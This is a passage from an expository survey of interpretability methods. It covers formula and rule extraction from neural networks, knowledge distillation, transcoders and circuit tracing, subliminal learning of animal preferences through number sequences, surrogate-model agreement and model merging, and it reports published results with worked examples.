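| (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 16 | 0.47 |
| (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 |

Here m₂ is the mass of the other particle, and Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical distances. Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the largest fractional drop in error for each added unit of complexity. Raising the complexity from 14 to 16 cuts the error by a factor of five, while raising it from 16 to 18 barely reduces it further, so they select the middle formula. This formula is the correct law, because dividing the separation by r gives a direction, and dividing by r again gives a force that weakens as 1/r.

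### A formula for dark matter

The simulated particles obeyed laws that the researchers already knew. Cranmer and colleagues then turned to a problem without a known formula, in a simulation of the universe containing 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter is at each halo, δ = (density − average density)/average density, from the halo's own properties and those of its neighbours. With the penalty, the graph network used one of its 100 message components and let the other 99 shrink to almost nothing. Symbolic regression on that component and on φᵛ gave

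δᵢ ≈ C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos and the C's are constants. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. It has seven fitted constants and the other has three, so some of that improvement could come from the extra flexibility.

Because the equation is readable, we can check what it computes, which would be difficult with the network. The fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, so once the distance term dominates the denominator, doubling a neighbour's distance divides its contribution by about a million. The sum therefore mostly adds up the mass within a certain radius. The hand-designed formula did much the same, with a sharp cutoff at 20 distance units.

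To test the range of the formula, they removed the densest 20% of halos, those with δ above 1, and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The search found a formula of the same form. These are the average errors:

| | Halos like those in training | Denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar halos and much more accurate on unfamiliar ones. This is striking because a distilled model would normally inherit the original model's mistakes. But the formula was only partly distilled from the network. Symbolic regression took its form from the network, and then Cranmer and colleagues refitted its constants to the simulation data, to avoid accumulating errors from two rounds of approximation.

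The table also implies that the formula describes the network poorly. The network is off by 0.142 on average and the formula by 0.089 on the same halos, so their predictions must differ by at least 0.053 on average. An auditor who relied on the formula would wrongly expect the network to do well on dense halos. A cosmologist would welcome the disagreement because the formula is more accurate, although the test covers only one simulation and one way of dividing the halos, and it compares the formula with simulated matter rather than the real universe.

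### Close agreement that misses the point

A formula can fail in the opposite way, by matching a network closely but describing the world badly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, compared three models on several datasets: a neural network, a linear model trained on the real data, and a linear surrogate trained to imitate the network. The comparison used R², the share of variation that a model accounts for. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in the real costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in the real costs, and the linear model trained on them accounted for 78%.

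The surrogate could lose the network's advantage and still score highly on fidelity because that advantage came from a small part of the network's output. The network beat the direct linear model by 9 percentage points, and the surrogate left out 8% of the variation in the network's predictions. Fidelity counts all variation equally, whether or not it matters for accuracy.

However, the surrogate's gap to the direct linear model needs another explanation, since both are linear. If both are least-squares fits on the same people, the surrogate can't do better than the direct model, and its shortfall equals the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. That part would be 78 − 67 = 11 points out of the network's total error of 13. A well-trained network should have little linear error. The insurance network may have been poorly trained, or the figures may come from a small test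 set, so the drop to 67% probably overstates how much a surrogate usually loses. The warning about fidelity still holds, because the surrogate would have missed the network's advantage even if it had matched the direct linear model.

Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes, and built a linear surrogate for it. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 both on areas in that income range and on the richest tenth. Its typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 lower on the richest tenth, so fidelity didn't show which model was more accurate.

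A straight line outperformed its network on unfamiliar inputs, though there is little reason to think house prices follow a linear law. Simple models can extrapolate better just because they curve less, so the dark-matter formula's success with dense halos is weaker evidence that it has the right form than it first appears.

### Simplifications that break on new inputs

If the goal is to understand the network itself, a simplified version should at least behave like it in unfamiliar situations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified attention layers inside small transformers rather than extracting whole rules, but researchers have long used one of their methods, replacing activations with a few typical values, to extract rules from older kinds of network.

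Their first transformers learned to complete strings of brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The first layer of the trained models seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the matching bracket. The models were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

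Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's queries and keys, the lists of numbers that determine where attention goes. They kept only the directions in which these lists varied most across 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but it often failed on new ones where the original succeeded. The strongest directions seemed to record coarse facts, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which is often enough for familiar strings. The original also used finer distinctions, which the simplification removed because they varied less.

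Another simplification forced the second layer to put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. A researcher who studied it would instead have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

Similar gaps appeared in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java programs. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time, agreement with the original model was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go programs than on Java. In the worst case, simplifying a head that helps copy names from earlier in a program reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Agreement was not clearly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket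 comes next. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

Choosing directions from a wider range of inputs might help with some of these failures. The method would still miss a feature that varies little everywhere but matters a lot on a few inputs, because it keeps whatever varies most.

### Two inputs that are always equal

An extracted rule can also be wrong about the network without making any mistakes on the available data. Suppose a hospital's records contain two yes-or-no facts about each patient: x₁, whether the patient had a fever, and x₂, whether a nurse gave them a drug for it. In these records every patient with a fever received the drug and nobody else did, so x₁ = x₂. A network learns to predict a complication that occurred in exactly the patients with a fever. Two rules now describe the network perfectly:

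- Rule A: predict the complication if x₁ = 1.
- Rule B: predict the complication if x₂ = 1.

Rule A and Rule B both have zero disagreement with the network on the records and the same complexity, so the formula at the start of this section gives them the same score. More records of the same kind would not distinguish them, but an intervention would. We could feed the network an invented patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for which Rule A predicts an output of 1 and Rule B predicts 0.

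A network simple enough to work out by hand shows what can happen. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It is correct on every record whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, so 0.7 and 0.3 do as well as 0.5 and 0.5. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference w₁ − w₂ therefore keeps the value d that it had at random initialisation, and training ends with

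w₁ = (1 + d)/2 and w₂ = (1 − d)/2

With d = 0.4, the network's output for the invented patient is 0.7. If the hospital counts anything above 0.5 as a yes, Rule A is right about this network. With d = −0.4, the output is 0.3 and Rule B is right. A second training run on the same records could therefore change which rule is right, even though both networks give the same output for every real patient. With weight decay, the two weights would end up nearly equal, and neither rule would describe the network well.

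The intervention shows which rule fits the network, but not whether the fever or the drug causes the complication. Finding the cause would require real patients who had only the fever or only the drug.

Inputs in real data are seldom exactly equal, but many overlap enough to cause similar problems. Vidal and Ferry describe how models with nearly the same accuracy often rely on different inputs, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Query-based methods such as TREPAN can help here because they test the network on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data. But the user then has to decide which of these combinations are worth matching, since the network's outputs on them may be accidents of its starting weights.

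### Results on the five tests

Extraction does best on the tests when the network's layout already suits the problem. Cranmer and colleagues tried to recover the force law in eight simulations with four kinds of graph network. They succeeded in all eight when they limited the messages to the right number of components, in six with the penalty on message size, in four with a different penalty, and in none with the unconstrained network. This is useful evidence for the **control** test because the procedure doesn't produce a correct-looking law from just any accurate network. They also ran symbolic regression directly on the simulation data, which produced a meaningless equation that fitted poorly, so the network contributed something the search could not find alone. A stricter control would train a network on shuffled accelerations and check that the procedure finds no simple law.

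There is less evidence on whether repeating a distillation gives the same result. The eight simulations are different problems rather than repeated runs of one. The dark-matter formula kept its form when the densest halos were missing, and its constants hardly changed, with C₇ going from 20.3 to 21.3. But Boix-Adserà cites studies of distillation in general which found that repeated attempts need a significant amount of data to consistently produce the same model. A tree extracted from a few thousand queries may therefore be one of several that fit about equally well.

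The dark-matter formula passes the **range** test as a description of the simulation but fails it as a description of the network. The simplified transformers, which were meant only to describe the original models, also fail it.

On the **intervention** test, a rule extracted from outputs alone, like the one-line rule for modular addition, predicts nothing about the effects of changes inside the network. The graph-network method could do better, because each formula stands in for a particular part of the network. Replacing φᵉ with its formula and leaving the rest unchanged would test whether the formula captures what that part does. Cranmer and colleagues did replace the learned functions with formulas, but they then refitted the constants, which weakens the test because the new constants can compensate for errors in the formulas.

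Extraction succeeds most clearly on the **use** test. A person can calculate with the dark-matter formula and adapt it. When Cranmer and colleagues repeated the analysis without masses, they got a similar formula that used the relative speeds of neighbouring halos instead. Its error of 0.120 was about the same as that of the hand-designed formula, which needs masses. They suggest that speed can replace mass because heavier halos pull their neighbours in faster. This gives cosmologists a physical idea to test and a formula based on velocities, which they can observe more directly than masses.

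## What does distilling a model into another network show?

Most distillation produces another neural network rather than a decision tree or a formula. Engineers use it to get a smaller or cheaper-to-run model that behaves like a large one. The student is usually as hard to read as its teacher, so it isn't obvious that we could learn anything from it.

In the standard method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A classifier's last layer gives each class k a score z_k, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

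p_k = exp(z_k/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The number τ is called the temperature. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 8 for "cat", 5 for "lynx" and 0 for "truck". At τ = 1 the probabilities are 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%. At τ = 4 they are 62%, 29% and 8%, so a student can more easily learn that this cat looks more like a lynx than a truck.

The loss, as Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, write it, is

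(1 − α)·E[KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)] + α·E[KL(y ‖ p_student)]

KL(p ‖ q) is Σ_k p_k log(p_k/q_k), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The first term compares the teacher's and student's probabilities at the chosen temperature. The second compares the student's ordinary probabilities with the true labels y. If α is 0, the student is trained only to match the teacher.

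A teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes help a student learn. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained pairs of students that differed only in whether they learned from a teacher or from the true labels. They used a tenth of the teacher's training images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The students trained on labels reached about 35% accuracy, and the distilled students about 61%. Spreading a little probability evenly over all the wrong classes raised accuracy by less than one point, so the benefit came from the information in the teacher's probabilities about which classes resemble each other.

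But that knowledge is now in the student's weights, where it is no easier to read. To get around this, *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adserà, 2025) suggests guessing that a trained network has a certain structure, then distilling it into students with that structure. If a student matches the teacher, the structure is sufficient to reproduce what the teacher does. Boix-Adserà's earlier extraction of decision trees took the same approach, but the test does not require a readable student.

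### A layer as a mixture of experts

Boix-Adserà applied this idea to the MLP layers of language models. In an ordinary MLP layer, every neuron takes part in the calculation for every input. A mixture of experts instead has many small networks, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each input:

f(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x)·fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the router sets gᵢ(x) to zero for all but k experts. Many recent language models contain such layers by design. Boix-Adserà hypothesizes that ordinary MLP layers come to behave approximately like them during training.

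He took the middle MLP layer from each of three small language models, Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M. To get realistic inputs, he ran Wikipedia text through the earlier layers and recorded about 4 million activations. He then trained student networks to reproduce each layer's outputs. The sparse students had 10,000 or 100,000 experts of one neuron each, plus a small dense part that was always on. The dense students were ordinary MLPs with as many neurons as were active at once in the sparse students.

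On the real activations, the sparse students reproduced the layer better than dense students with the same number of active neurons. For Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M, some sparse students matched dense students with eight times as many active neurons. One sparse student of Pythia-70M, with 256 active neurons, reproduced all but 2.3% of the variation in the layer's output.

Boix-Adserà then repeated the experiment with artificial inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. These had the same averages, spreads and pairwise correlations as the real activations, but none of their finer structure. The sparse students had almost no advantage on these inputs. This is a good result on the **control** test because it rules out the explanation that sparse students are simply better at imitating MLP layers on any input.

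Two theorems suggest why the inputs matter. The first is about Gaussian inputs that vary equally in every direction. If a sparse mixture activates fewer than half as many neurons as the input has dimensions, it can't closely approximate even the function that returns its input unchanged, unless it has an exponentially large number of combinations of experts. For all the inputs that activate the same few experts, the mixture uses only a few directions of the input and loses the rest of the information.

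The second theorem assumes that every input combines at most k vectors from a fixed dictionary, and that these vectors are nearly perpendicular. Earlier research had found that activations in language models are approximately combinations of a few dictionary vectors. Under the theorem's assumptions, a mixture with one single-neuron expert per dictionary vector can approximate any linear function with only k experts active. For example, if every input is one of 1,000 perpendicular vectors, the mixture can return it unchanged with one active neuron, while a dense layer needs 1,000. Boix-Adserà extends this result to nonlinear functions in which the dictionary vectors interact in simple ways.

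However, the second theorem also weakens the case that the experiment revealed something about the layer, because it covers every linear function, including one with random weights. The sparse students may therefore have succeeded because of the structure of the activations, regardless of what the layer had learned. A second control could test this by keeping the real activations and replacing the layer's weights with random ones. If sparse students did equally well, the finding would be about the activations.

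The Gaussian experiment also shows that the hypothesis fails the **range** test as a description of the layer. The same weights process both kinds of input, but on Gaussian inputs a sparse mixture describes the layer no better than a dense one. The evidence supports the claim that a sparse function is sufficient on activations from ordinary text. It doesn't show that the layer selects experts internally, and all of the layer's neurons still take part on every input. The missing 2.3% could also matter to later layers.

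The sparse students store far more neurons than the dense students they beat, and are simpler only in that few of those neurons are active at once. Researchers can test the hypothesis without examining all 100,000 experts, but they would have to examine them to learn what the layer does with a particular sentence.

### Students that people can read

**Transcoders**, the wide stand-ins for single layers mentioned earlier, are meant for that kind of reading. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, trained them to imitate the MLP layers of language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion weights. Only a few of a transcoder's units, called features, are active on any input. Its training loss is roughly

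‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ·Σᵢ zᵢ(x)

where T(x) is the transcoder's output and zᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, which is never negative. The second term is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. A higher λ makes the transcoder sparser and usually easier to read, but less accurate.

A researcher can find out what a feature responds to by collecting the passages that activate it. Connections between features are also easy to calculate. Feature i adds its activation times a fixed vector dᵢ to the model's running list of numbers, and a feature j in a later layer reads that list with another fixed vector eⱼ. Leaving aside the attention layers and rescaling in between, the direct effect of i on j is

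zᵢ(x)·(dᵢ·eⱼ)

dᵢ·eⱼ is the same for every text, so it describes a connection in the student's weights, and zᵢ(x) measures how strongly the current text uses that connection. An ordinary MLP layer has so many neurons active at once that such a list of connections would be too long to work with. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as sparse autoencoders. Those are similar networks, but they reconstruct the activations at one point in the model instead of imitating a layer's calculation.

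Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic went further in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), replacing all the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads the input to one MLP layer and helps to predict the outputs of that layer and every later one. They call the result a replacement model and trace the connections between its features to draw a graph of how it reaches an answer.

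Errors add up across the layers. According to Knowledge Atlas' notes on *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model's top prediction for the next word fragment matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts. An explanation of this replacement model would therefore often explain a different answer from the one the original gave.

Researchers correct for a transcoder's errors with a local replacement model, which Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes. For a single prompt, they measure the difference between the original layer's output and the transcoder's, and add it to the transcoder's output. The local model then gives exactly the same answer as the original. The correction would produce this match for any transcoder, even an untrained one, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. The evidence has to come from how much of the calculation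 runs through readable features, and from whether changing those features has the predicted effects in the original model.

A replacement model can describe the wrong mechanism even when it is accurate without any correction. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical model whose workings are known. Suppose a model receives three facts, A, B and C. Its first layer computes whether A and B both hold, and its second layer combines the result with C. A faithful transcoder would have one feature for each step, so two features would be active when all three facts hold.

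A cross-layer transcoder can do the same job with two features in the first layer. One responds to "A, B and C" and writes the outputs of both layers directly, and the other responds to "A and B without C". At most one feature is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours this version, and its outputs are just as accurate. But it fails the **intervention** test. If someone erased the first layer's result before it reached the second layer, the real model could no longer detect that all three facts hold, while the transcoder predicts that it still could.

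The study also gives preliminary evidence that, in real language models, cross-layer transcoders and ordinary ones sometimes imply very different mechanisms for the same behaviour. It's unclear how common this is, but making a student sparser can evidently make it less faithful, even when it makes no errors.

### What a recurrent student struggles to copy

A student's failures can also be informative. A transformer's attention layers can look back at every earlier word in a text. A recurrent network instead keeps a summary h of fixed size and updates it with each new word:

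h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D_t x_t

Here x_t is the list of numbers for the current word, y_t is the layer's output, and A_t to D_t are tables of numbers that depend on learned weights. Keeping only a summary of the earlier text saves memory on long texts, but the network can't recover a detail that the summary has lost.

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) distilled Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer from Meta, into a recurrent network one layer at a time. Each new layer received the output of Llama's previous layer and learned to reproduce the output of the Llama layer it replaced. The assembled network scored 64% on tests of knowledge and common sense, close to Llama's 69%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, it scored 33% against Llama's 67%.

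They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most swaps made little difference or lowered the MMLU score further, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring only attention head 24 in that layer raised it to 44%, and adding head 27 brought it to 50%.

These heads help the model find the letter of the right answer. A head in layer 16 gathers the contents of each answer option into the line break that follows it. Head 24 in layer 17 then compares the line breaks and picks out the right option. In a version of Llama without its last layers, switching off either head cut the MMLU score from 66% to about 25%. The student did badly on MMLU mostly because it was bad at matching the information it had learned to the letters A to D.

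The student could have failed just because it was poorly trained. The swaps are a useful control for this because restoring attention helps in one place and hardly anywhere else. The heads can still be replaced, but with difficulty. In this experiment, Bick and colleagues trained the layers separately, without adjusting the whole student afterwards. In a recurrent student with more complete training, they found a weaker version of the same mechanism in the same two layers, spread over more heads. Llama also has some spare capacity, since its accuracy at looking up one of 20 entries in a list fell only from 86% to 62% without head 24.

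The finding also passes the **use** test. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, used it to decide which attention heads to keep when distilling Llama-3.2-1B. They switched off the model's 512 heads one at a time and measured how much worse it became at looking up entries in an artificial list. They kept the heads whose loss did the most harm and distilled the others into recurrent heads. The table gives the students' average scores as a percentage of the teacher's.

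| Attention heads kept | Knowledge tests | Tests that require looking things up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101% | 49% |
| 5 | 100% | 88% |
| 10 | 101% | 95% |
| 20 | 102% | 96% |

So the artificial lists were enough to identify heads that mattered on quite different tasks, including school mathematics problems. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, keeping 10 heads similarly raised the second score from 52% to 96%. Earlier methods, which placed attention at fixed intervals, needed at least a quarter of the heads to do as well.

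### Students that disagree with their teachers

Students often make different predictions from their teachers even without the obvious handicap that recurrent students have. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton and colleagues (2021) found that a student's predictions can be very different from its teacher's even when the student has the capacity to match them perfectly. These differences sometimes make the student more accurate. When they added artificial images to the CIFAR-100 distillation data, agreement with the teacher rose while accuracy on test images fell.

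Lanzillotta and colleagues revisited this finding with different amounts of data. Students never agreed completely with their teachers, but those that gained most in accuracy from distillation also tended to gain most in agreement. The researchers conclude that imitation probably drives much of the benefit. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between accuracy and agreement.

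A similar contrast appears inside the networks. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Distilled image classifiers resembled their teacher more than classifiers trained on labels did. Distilled classifiers that began from different random weights also resembled each other more than label-trained ones did, which is encouraging for the **repetition** test. In language models, however, distilled students were often less similar to the teacher than students trained on ordinary text, so studying a distilled language model could easily mislead a researcher about its teacher's internals.

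*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) describes distillation as a lossy projection. Training compares teacher and student on a few measurable things, such as final answers, and places no direct constraint on the rest. A student can match its teacher's test score but lose the teacher's ability to recognise when it is unsure, resistance to misleading inputs or accuracy on rare cases. Wang cites a study that tested distilled code models by rewriting programs without changing what they do. It found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% between teachers and students that did not show up in accuracy scores.

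Wang proposes that developers publish a statement of what each student has lost in distillation. Researchers could use this to tell which conclusions about the student can safely be applied to the teacher.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that its training data don't seem to contain. Alex Cloud and co-workers reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything but the numbers from its answers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those numbers. This student then often named the same animal as its favourite. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with wolves. One group of students mentioned wolves in 50% of their answers, up from 9%.

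Cloud and co-workers explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. Suppose both begin with weights w, and a small amount of training moves the teacher to w + Δ. For an input x, the gap between the teacher's output and the student's is then about JΔ, where J is a table of how quickly each output changes with each weight. If the student takes a training step of size η to reduce the squared gap, its weights change by about δ = ηJᵀJΔ. It follows that

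Δ·δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. When the student learns to continue numbers as the teacher does, it also moves at least slightly in the direction that made the teacher prefer wolves. If the two had started from different weights, the gap between them would also reflect that difference, and the argument would no longer hold.

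Other evidence seemed to confirm that shared starting weights are necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher converts its preference into numbers in an essentially random way, so only a student with nearly the same internal structure could convert them back. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues tested preferences for three animals in both directions between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026).

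But Tang, Anand and Paulo have since found transfer between models with different starting weights (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that differed in starting weights, in the order of their original training data, or in both. For each combination, they trained thousands of students on a teacher's numbers and compared them with control students whose teacher lacked the preference.

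| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Both, as copies of one model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increase is in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. Shared starting weights clearly increase transfer in these models, but some occurs without them. In OLMo models, sharing the starting weights mattered no more than sharing the original training data. Tang and colleagues also found weak transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs.

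Part of the signal is in simple number frequencies. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number appeared first in the teacher's sequences, then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

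Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which takes less computing power and learns a small correction to each table of weights. Tang and colleagues got transfer when fine-tuning all the weights, but in a much smaller model. The effect also depends on the wording around the questions. When Nief and colleagues left out the standard instruction that had preceded the numbers in training, the students mentioned wolves 13% of the time instead of 50%. Generating new numbers from the same teacher also changed the results much more than retraining on the same numbers, so an experiment with a single set of numbers would do poorly on the **repetition** test.

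Because of subliminal learning, researchers who use distillation to study a model can't reliably tell from the training data what the student has learned. If the student starts as a copy of the model its teacher was trained from, it may behave like the teacher for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis being tested. Starting the student from random weights, as one would with a new mixture of experts, reduces this risk.

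### Agreeing on answers, reasons and internals

It helps to state exactly what a student and its teacher agree on. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) separate three levels of agreement in *Surrogate Fidelity*, which examines whether researchers can learn about a closed model by studying an open one, whose weights anyone can download. Their models were trained independently, but the same measurements would work for a student and its teacher.

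The first level is **predictions**, measured by each model's log-odds, ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false), on true-or-false questions about a short passage. The second is **attributions**, measured by how much ℓ changes when one sentence is deleted, which shows how heavily the model relied on that sentence. If deleting a sentence lowers ℓ from 3.0 to 0.5, its attribution is 2.5. The third is **mechanisms**, which are compared using the models' attention patterns and how their internal activations change after the deletions.

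They measured agreement with r², which is 1 when a straight line relates the two models' numbers exactly. The first two rows below cover eleven models, and the other rows cover the five whose internals they could examine.

| What the researchers compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.72 |
| Attributions | 0.45 |
| Mechanisms: attention to each sentence | 0.90 |
| Mechanisms: size of the internal response to a deletion | 0.84 |
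| Mechanisms: how far that response points towards "true" or "false" | 0.20 |

Models that gave the same answers thus often relied on different sentences. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered agreement on attributions to 0.17. The high agreement on attention is misleading, because one model's attention barely predicted which sentences another model relied on (r² = 0.002). Two models can have similar internals and still fail the **intervention** test as explanations of each other.

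However, the gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on attributions is partly an artifact. Two accurate models will both score true statements high and false ones low, which raises their agreement on predictions. Among true statements alone, agreement was 0.50 on predictions and 0.43 on attributions, and among false ones it was 0.41 and 0.43. The safer conclusion is that agreement was modest for both predictions and attributions once the correct answer was held fixed.

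An open model can still be a useful guide to a closed one in some cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence mattered most to OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a simple rule based on shared words. On the other questions, it was right 47% of the time. A distilled student might do better because it learns from the model it is supposed to explain. However, training it only on the teacher's answers targets just the first level.

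## What does averaging or joining two trained models show?

A researcher can combine two networks' weights into one network and check whether it still works, instead of comparing the two networks' answers. Researchers call this **merging**, and its simplest form averages each pair of corresponding weights. The average can fail even when the networks differ only in the order of their units, so a failure doesn't prove that they do the job in different ways.

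Let θ_A and θ_B be the complete lists of weights of two networks with the same layout. **Linear interpolation** moves from one to the other in a straight line:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B

This gives network A at t = 0, network B at t = 1 and their average at t = 0.5. The **loss barrier** is the greatest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

max over t of [L(θ(t)) − (1 − t)L(θ_A) − tL(θ_B)]

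For example, if both networks have a loss of 0.2 and the worst point between them has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.3. Two networks are **linearly connected** if the barrier is close to zero.

### Swapping two units

The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose network A has two hidden units and computes

relu(x) − relu(−x)

which equals x for every input. Its input weights are (1, −1), and so are its output weights. Network B is network A with the two units swapped, so its input and output weights are both (−1, 1). It also computes x.

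At a fraction t of the way from A to B, the input weights and the output weights are both (1 − 2t, −(1 − 2t)). The network multiplies each signal by an input weight and an output weight, so it computes (1 − 2t)²x. For inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, its mean squared error is (1 − (1 − 2t)²)².

| Position on the line | What the network computes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 (network A) | x | 0 |
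| t = 0.1 | 0.64x | 0.13 |
| t = 0.25 | 0.25x | 0.56 |
| t = 0.5 (the average) | 0 | 1 |
| t = 1 (network B) | x | 0 |

Networks A and B both output x, but averaging their weights gives a network that outputs 0 for every input, whereas averaging their outputs would give x. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Weight-Averaged Model-merging* that the two methods give the same result for a purely linear layer but can differ when a function like relu follows it. Here, the first unit receives x in network A and −x in network B, so averaging the weights cancels these signals before they reach relu.

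Swapping B's units back makes it identical to A and removes the barrier. This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry, and the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of units. The 512 neurons in the MLP layer of the modular-addition network can be ordered in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways, all of which compute the same function.

Rescaling a network's weights, like reordering, can leave its function intact. If we multiply both of network A's input weights by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, it still computes x. But the average of the original and rescaled versions computes 3.025x, with an error of 4.1. Treating a barrier as a sign of different mechanisms therefore fails the **control** test unless we first rule out such symmetries.

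### When separate training runs are connected

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Jonathan Frankle and co-workers studied when training runs become connected. They copied a network and trained both copies on the same data, but in different random orders and with different random alterations to the examples. If the finished copies were linearly connected, they called the network stable at the point of copying. They found that standard image classifiers become stable early in training, according to *Model Merging* (2026). A later study, cited in *Deep Model Merging* (Khan, Nief and colleagues, 2024), put this point within the first two or three passes through the data.

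Networks that start from different random weights usually have a barrier between them. In 2021 Rahim Entezari and co-workers conjectured that the order of the units is to blame, and that ordinary training runs would be linearly connected if someone found the right reordering. Samuel Ainsworth and co-workers looked for such reorderings in *Git Re-Basin* (2022). Khan and colleagues describe their three methods:

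- Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs.
- Weight matching pairs units with similar weights.
- The third method adjusts the order directly to lower the barrier.

In the example above, weight matching multiplies each of A's weights by its counterpart in B and adds up the products. The total is −4 in the original order and +4 with B's units swapped, so the method chooses the swap. A large network has too many possible orders to try them all, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so the method improves the order one layer at a time and may miss the best answer.

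These methods often removed most of the barrier between separately trained networks, though they did worse on narrow networks and early in training. Jordan and co-workers traced much of the remaining barrier to averaging, which makes activations vary less. If two units' activations vary independently by the same amount, their average varies only about 71% as much, and this shrinkage can build up from layer to layer. Rescaling the activations lowered the barriers by 60% to 100%.

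Successful averaging after reordering is useful for the **repetition** test because two networks whose weights look completely different may have learned similar features and stored them in a different order. Comparing the weights directly would miss this, but aligning and averaging them can reveal it. However, *Understanding Permutation Based Model Merging with Feature Visualizations* points out that researchers know little about these merged networks beyond their accuracy, so high accuracy is only indirect evidence that the features match.

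Transformers are harder to align because they have more symmetries. For example, rotating all the queries and keys in an attention head by the same angle leaves every score qᵢ·kⱼ unchanged, and the angle can take any value. Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone point to these continuous symmetries in a conference tutorial, also called *Model Merging*, when they discuss *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. That 2025 paper by Theus and co-workers extended the idea to transformers. A barrier that remains after reordering alone is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between two transformers.

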